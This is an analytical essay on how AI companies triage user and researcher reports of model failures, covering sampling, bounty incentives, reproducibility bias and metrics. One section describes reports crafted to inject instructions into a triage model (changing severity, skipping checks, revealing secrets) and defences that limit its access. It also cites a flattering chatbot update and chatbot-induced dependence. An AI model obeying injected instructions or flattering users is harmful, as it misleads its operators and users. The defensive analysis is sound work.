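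If a company allows automatic closures, staff should re-examine a random sample of the closed reports. If they check 300 and find no serious ones, they can be about 95% confident that serious reports make up less than 1% of automatic closures. With 50,000 automatic closures a year, that could still be almost 500 serious reports, so the sample has to be larger where the possible harm is grave.

The person making the final decision can also adopt the reporter's framing, or the model's. In Elastic's system, a second AI model scores each report before it receives the first analysis. Similarly, staff could read the original message in serious cases before reading the model's summary.

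### Reports written to manipulate the model

Anyone who can file a report can write text that the triage model will read. Elastic considers this the most likely way to attack its system because it requires no special access. A report might contain instructions to change the report's severity rating, skip a check or reveal confidential information. If a system learns from reports, a series of them could also gradually change what it accepts.

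The same weakness makes the mail leak possible, and telling the model to ignore such instructions is not a sufficient defence. Elastic instead limits what a manipulated model could do. The model cannot contact researchers, open engineering tickets, or access the password for the bounty platform, and each analysis starts from a clean copy of the system. A company that retrains its model on past decisions should use only those that a person has confirmed.

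## How triage choices decide which problems get fixed

Before a company repairs a failure, someone has to notice it and report it. Staff then have to accept the report, rank it high enough to be investigated, and reproduce the problem. Some failures drop out at each step, and some kinds drop out far more often than others. Two equally common failures can therefore have very different chances of being repaired.

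### Two equally common failures

Suppose that in one year a company's agent deletes files belonging to 10,000 users, and its chatbot makes another 10,000 so dependent on it that they withdraw from friends and family. The rates in the table are invented.

| Step | Deleted files | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Someone notices | 90%: 9,000 | 10%: 1,000 |
| Someone reports it | 10%: 900 | 2%: 20 |
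| Staff accept the report | 90%: 810 | 30%: 6 |
| Staff rank it high enough to investigate | 50%: 405 | 10%: 0.6 |
| Engineers reproduce it | 60%: 243 | 5%: 0.03 |

With an expected 0.03 reproduced cases of dependence, engineers have about a 3% chance of reproducing even one. Suppose that after reproducing a failure they have an 80% chance of fixing the deletions and a 20% chance of fixing the dependence. The overall chances of repair are then 80% for the deletions and 0.6% for the dependence. The two problems differ by at most a factor of 12 at any single step in the table, but these differences multiply to an 8,100-fold difference in reproduced cases.

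The company's database would contain 900 reports of deleted files and 20 of dependence. A manager who relied only on those counts would conclude that deletions were 45 times as common.

Because the rates multiply, doubling any of them doubles the number of cases that engineers can expect to reproduce. The best step to improve is therefore the easiest one to change, which may not be the one with the lowest rate. A company can rewrite its acceptance rules quickly, but teaching users to recognise dependence would take years.

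The calculation treats each report separately, but in practice one rule can close all 20 reports about dependence, or a determined employee can get them all investigated.

### Noticing and reporting

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. Some of those users may have noticed the failure and moved on. When the researchers replaced the original 2024 answers with answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense.

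People can recognise some harms only by comparing their treatment with other people's. A rejected loan applicant, for example, cannot see how the same system treated everyone else. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people testing algorithms were unsure whether a behaviour was harmful, especially when they did not know how others had experienced it.

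The best figures on reporting come from medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions found by intensive monitoring with those in the official reporting system. The median study found that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Each report represents about 17 reactions at the median rate, between five and six at 82%, and 50 at 98%. Multiplying reports by a standard factor therefore can't recover the true number of reactions.

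Even severe harm often goes unreported. In hospital studies, the median under-reporting rate for more serious reactions was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin detach. The national programme received reports of only 4% of them. Local practice can make a large difference, as at one Australian centre where staff reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

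These figures mostly describe health professionals. A 2009 review strongly linked under-reporting to their knowledge and attitudes. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated that review. Chatbot users usually have no training in what to report or where, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

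There is much less evidence on who reports AI failures. Even among the AI flaw researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted, many did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems in their survey allow anonymous reports, and the lack of anonymity in the others may discourage employees or patients from reporting. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described on Reddit, found that some kinds of failure come up more often in some communities than in others. Those communities may use agents for different tasks or may just complain about different things, and it is impossible to tell which from the posts alone.

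Nobody appears to have published reporting rates for AI failures by language, so nine reports of the dosage error from speakers of one language could be most of the cases or a tiny fraction of them. Dai and colleagues describe a Mozilla study in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube recommendations they regretted. Non-English speakers were the most seriously affected. A company that offers its reporting form only in English could miss such a group.

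### What companies accept and pay for

Even vendors whose policies mention AI often exclude hallucinations, jailbreaks and harmful output. Piao and colleagues found that 79% of the policies that mention AI list ineligible kinds of flaw, compared with 41% of other policies. However, policies that mention AI are also more likely to promise researchers some protection from legal action (67%, compared with 18% of other policies). Researchers who fear a lawsuit have good reason to avoid vendors that don't promise this protection.

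A company may also be less likely to review an exclusion once it is in place. If it turns away reports of biased answers, it receives fewer of them, and the small number can then look like evidence that the exclusion does no harm.

Payments influence what researchers look for within the accepted categories. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for reported flaws from $31,337 to $101,010. The higher amount applied to flaws in the systems with the greatest global impact, while rewards for the lowest of the four tiers stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened next in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using data on 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024.

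Confirmed flaws in the top tier rose by three a month. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose by 157%. The share of flaws in the third tier fell significantly, which suggests that some researchers moved their effort instead of adding to it. The total rose by about 37%, but the tests did not firmly establish that the rewards caused this increase. Two Google programmes with unchanged rewards showed no significant change.

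The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers each month, but they coincided with the arrival of a small group of very productive ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals respond to money, but people who come across a flaw while using a product respond little once the payment covers the trouble of reporting it. The parent who reports the self-harm reply belongs to the second group, so larger bounties would be unlikely to bring in more such reports.

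OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. An exceptional critical finding can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI multiplies the payout for high-quality reports and says that a reliable proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, helps engineers develop a fix. A five-tier loyalty programme gives larger bonuses to researchers in higher tiers.

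OpenAI launched its separate safety bounty in March with a maximum of $7,500, about one twenty-third of the new security maximum. If researchers who report flaws to OpenAI behave like those who report to Google, the higher security maximum will attract professionals to critical security flaws, and some may neglect less profitable problems. It is too early to tell whether that has happened. Google's results also predate the widespread use of AI to find bugs, which makes it easier to look for several kinds of flaw at once.

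### Whose reports lead to a repair

Once staff accept a report, whether the problem gets fixed can depend on who sent it. In *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Fixed*, Guo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2010) studied bugs in Windows Vista and Windows 7. Developers were more likely to fix a bug if the person who reported it had a better reputation, and if the people handling it were on the same team and worked near each other. A survey of 358 Microsoft employees supported these results.

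Wang and Kagdi (2018), in *A conceptual replication study on bugs that get fixed in open source*, found a similar pattern in four projects outside Microsoft. The reporter's reputation, the assigned developer's reputation and the number of comments on the bug had the strongest effects on whether it was fixed. Wang and Kagdi also built a model that predicted fixes using only information available when the report arrived. Developers fixed about 60% to 70% of the bugs the model predicted they would fix, and the model identified a similar share of all the fixed bugs.

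Part of this advantage may be deserved, because people with good reputations may describe real faults more clearly. *Works for Me! Cannot Reproduce* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2022) found that reports from active contributors were more likely to be reproducible. The number of comments is also hard to interpret, since discussion may lead to a repair or may happen because developers are already repairing the bug. Neither study of repairs shows how two equally good reports from different people would fare.

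For AI companies, the danger is greatest when software uses a reporter's record to set priorities. If the record counts only past repairs, someone who reports problems outside a company's scope can never build a good record. The parent has no record and probably knows nobody on the team that could change the model.

### Why reproducible faults win

Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that about 17% of reported software bugs are not reproducible. They examined 576 reports of such bugs in the browser Firefox and the programming tool Eclipse, and identified 11 factors that made the bugs hard to reproduce, including missing information and intermittent faults. In interviews and surveys, developers said they asked for more details or closed the reports.

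One of the reports closely resembles the deleted files. A user complained that Eclipse had wrongly removed documents from a project's build path, the list of places where the program looks for code. The report contained no concrete steps, logs or stack traces, so developers marked it "works for me" and abandoned it. (Not every closure was a mistake: between 27% and 31% of the 576 reports duplicated earlier bugs, which developers had already fixed.)

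Earlier reports can sometimes supply the missing evidence. Rahman and colleagues found 71 irreproducible bugs with links to 93 others, which contained useful material such as screenshots and test cases. If triagers close a vague report without linking it to similar ones, they may lose the best chance of reproducing it later.

Reproducing a failure does not always show where to fix it. The maintainers interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) considered reproduction critical, but four of them struggled to find the faulty code when they had only a demonstration and steps to reproduce the bug. A model's behaviour is even harder to trace because it may not come from a single faulty line of code.

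A discrete fault is still easier to verify and close, because an engineer can run the demonstration before and after the repair to show that the fault has gone. Bias cannot be checked with a single demonstration. Suppose a hiring assistant rejects 20% of CVs with familiar names and 22% of equally good CVs with foreign-sounding names. No single rejection would prove the bias, and testers would need about 6,500 CVs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single applicant therefore cannot provide the steps to reproduce the problem that a triager may ask for.

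Dependence has a similar problem because it develops over weeks. Dai and colleagues compare the flattering GPT-4o update with reports from the same period of "spiritual delusions", in which long conversations with ChatGPT seemed to draw people into severe mental health crises. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an explanation. When the paper first appeared in June 2025, the company had published nothing comparable about the delusions.

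The obvious explanation is that OpenAI could fix the flattery by restoring an old model, while many of the delusions had begun before the update. Dai and colleagues suspect that visibility also mattered. Flattery affected nearly everyone and made funny screenshots, and likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people agreed. The accounts of delusions appeared mainly as individual stories on Reddit and in magazine features. Both explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to separate their effects.

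Researchers can still collect evidence on diffuse harm if they ask different questions. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports through a survey for affected people and those who know them. Relatives and others are asked how the person's behaviour or emotions changed and whether the person withdrew from relationships, which investigators cannot learn from a transcript. Investigators cannot tell from 185 volunteered accounts how common the harm is, but they can learn what to look for.

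### How past repairs shape the next rule

Companies often use past triage decisions to write rules or train software for handling new reports. Suppose a company receives 1,000 security reports and 1,000 reports of dependence, and 10% of each describe a serious failure. Staff investigate 500 security reports and 100 dependence reports, chosen without regard to quality.

Investigators find 50 serious security failures and 10 serious cases of dependence. If the company treats every uninvestigated report as harmless, the apparent rates are 5% and 1%. If a new rule then divided the next 600 investigations in proportion to these rates, 500 would go to security and 100 to dependence. The original imbalance would continue indefinitely, and the data would seem to justify it.

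A rule that always takes the highest-scoring reports would be worse. All 600 investigations would go to security reports, and by the end of the second year the company would have found 60 more security failures but no additional dependence failures. Someone who looked only at that year's record could conclude that dependence was no longer a problem.

Dividing the serious cases by the number of investigated reports gives the correct rate of 10% for both. But staff normally investigate the most convincing reports, so even this rate can be misleading, and it cannot be calculated for a category that nobody investigates. The share of investigations reserved for randomly chosen reports provides some unbiased evidence.

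Triage decisions also influence what people outside the company report the following year. Researchers learn which findings are rewarded, and ordinary users learn that complaints achieve nothing.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting as a way to act on problems that no single report can prove. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator tries to learn how the system behaves, whereas ordinary bug bounties mostly resolve reports one at a time.

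Three kinds of organisation can run triage. A developer has the most information and can change the model directly, but it can also ignore or conceal the findings. A customer, such as a hospital that uses AI to write medical notes, can change its own guidelines and press the supplier for a fix. A regulator or charity is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports and has to rely on legal or public pressure.

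Two American systems show why aggregating reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks and other firms, which must respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found troubling trends in the same data. Officials do monitor VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, for side effects that appear unusually often, and a pattern can start an investigation even if nobody has proved any individual case.

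In the invented example, the company could investigate dependence whenever ten unconnected people reported it within a year. The 20 reports would pass that threshold if staff recorded them all, including the 14 they would normally reject. The company would no longer need to reproduce each case before looking into the problem. But the rule would not help people notice or report dependence. If only one in 500 affected people who noticed the problem had complained, the company would have had two reports and taken no action.

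A coordinated group could also abuse the threshold by filing enough complaints to trigger an investigation, much as groups flood products with bad reviews. Requiring independent accounts and checking a sample of transcripts would reduce this risk, but strict identity checks could deter the people whose reports are most needed.

Good evidence does not guarantee a repair. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's findings but never disclosed whether it had changed its recommendations because of them. Outside projects also depend on uncertain funding, and some have closed. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, so the case for one rests mainly on evidence from other fields.

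### Measuring agreement between triagers

To check its own triage, a company can have two people rate the same reports separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement mentioned earlier:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two triagers sort 100 reports into "serious" and "not serious". They call the same 10 serious and the same 70 not serious, and each calls another 10 serious that the other does not, so they agree on 80%. Since each calls 20% serious, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

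The 80% agreement is high because most reports are easy to dismiss. The two people agreed on only 10 of the 30 reports that at least one of them called serious. For comparison, two members of Piao's team reached a kappa of 0.816 when they labelled 100 policy passages using a written codebook, although sorting policy text is probably easier than judging harm.

A company with four severity levels can use a weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between Low and Critical more heavily than one between Medium and High. It should also calculate kappa for each question behind the rating, because a single overall figure doesn't show which definition needs work. CVSS assessors, for example, disagreed far more about Scope than about some other metrics.

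### Re-examining closed reports

Triagers can agree and still be wrong, so the random checks suggested for automatic closures should also cover reports that people closed. Suppose a company closed 30,000 reports last year and finds 2 serious ones in a random sample of 300. The best estimate for the whole year is 200 serious reports (2 ÷ 300 × 30,000), with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 720.

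Such a wide range can still support a decision, because even 24 serious reports may be too many if some involve children. To narrow the range, the company could examine 3,000 reports. If 20 were serious, the estimate would still be 200, but the range would be roughly 120 to 310.

Choosing the sample more carefully takes less work. If 1,000 of the closed reports mention children or self-harm, a simple random sample of 300 would include only about 10 of them. Staff could instead draw 150 from this group and 150 from the rest, calculate a rate for each group, and multiply it by the number of reports in that group.

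Staff will be unable to judge some closed reports because the company has deleted the transcripts. They should count these separately. If staff could not judge 30 of the 300, as many as 32 could have been serious, which would raise the estimate from 200 to up to 3,200.

A sample of user reports cannot reveal failures that nobody reported. To find those, a company has to examine ordinary conversations or survey its users, while protecting their privacy.

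### Replaying known failures

Staff can also test the current rules on the old records suggested earlier for studying warning signs, by applying the rules day by day to the reports that arrived before anyone recognised a failure. Anthropic could check whether its present rules would have triggered an investigation into Claude's August 2025 decline before late August and, if so, how many days sooner.

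The company should replay some uneventful months as well, to see how many extra investigations the rules would have required.

Replay tests have a serious weakness because the known failures they use have already made it through every step from harm to repair. A company can partly correct for this by writing test reports. For example, staff could describe the same mail leak once as a polished technical report from an established researcher and once as a short, clumsy message from a new account. If triagers escalated the first version much more often across many such pairs, presentation or reputation would be influencing their decisions. These tests would also help answer the question the Windows study left open. Triagers should know about the tests, and nobody should plant a fake emergency in a live queue.

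### Containment times and reopened cases

A company should measure time to containment from when the report arrives. Managers should look at the slowest cases as well as the median. If a company contains nine failures in two hours each and the tenth in 40 days, the median is still two hours.

A reopened case can mean that a repair did not work. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012) note in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened* that many reopened bugs could indicate an unstable system. The number of reopened cases needs to be read alongside containment time, because a team can look fast by declaring success too early. A low number is not always a good sign, since users may have given up.

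Staff can improve any of these measures without improving triage, particularly if managers turn them into targets.

| Measure | How staff could make it look better | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Choose easy reports or discuss them before rating | Draw reports at random and record each rating separately |
| Serious cases among closed reports | Leave doubtful reports "pending" so that they never enter the sample | Include reports that have been inactive for 30 days |
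| Replay of known failures | Adjust the rules until they catch the old cases | Keep some failures hidden from the people who write the rules |
| Time to containment | Start counting only when staff accept the report | Count from the day the message arrived |
| Reopened cases | Open a new ticket for the same fault | Count all later reports with the same cause |
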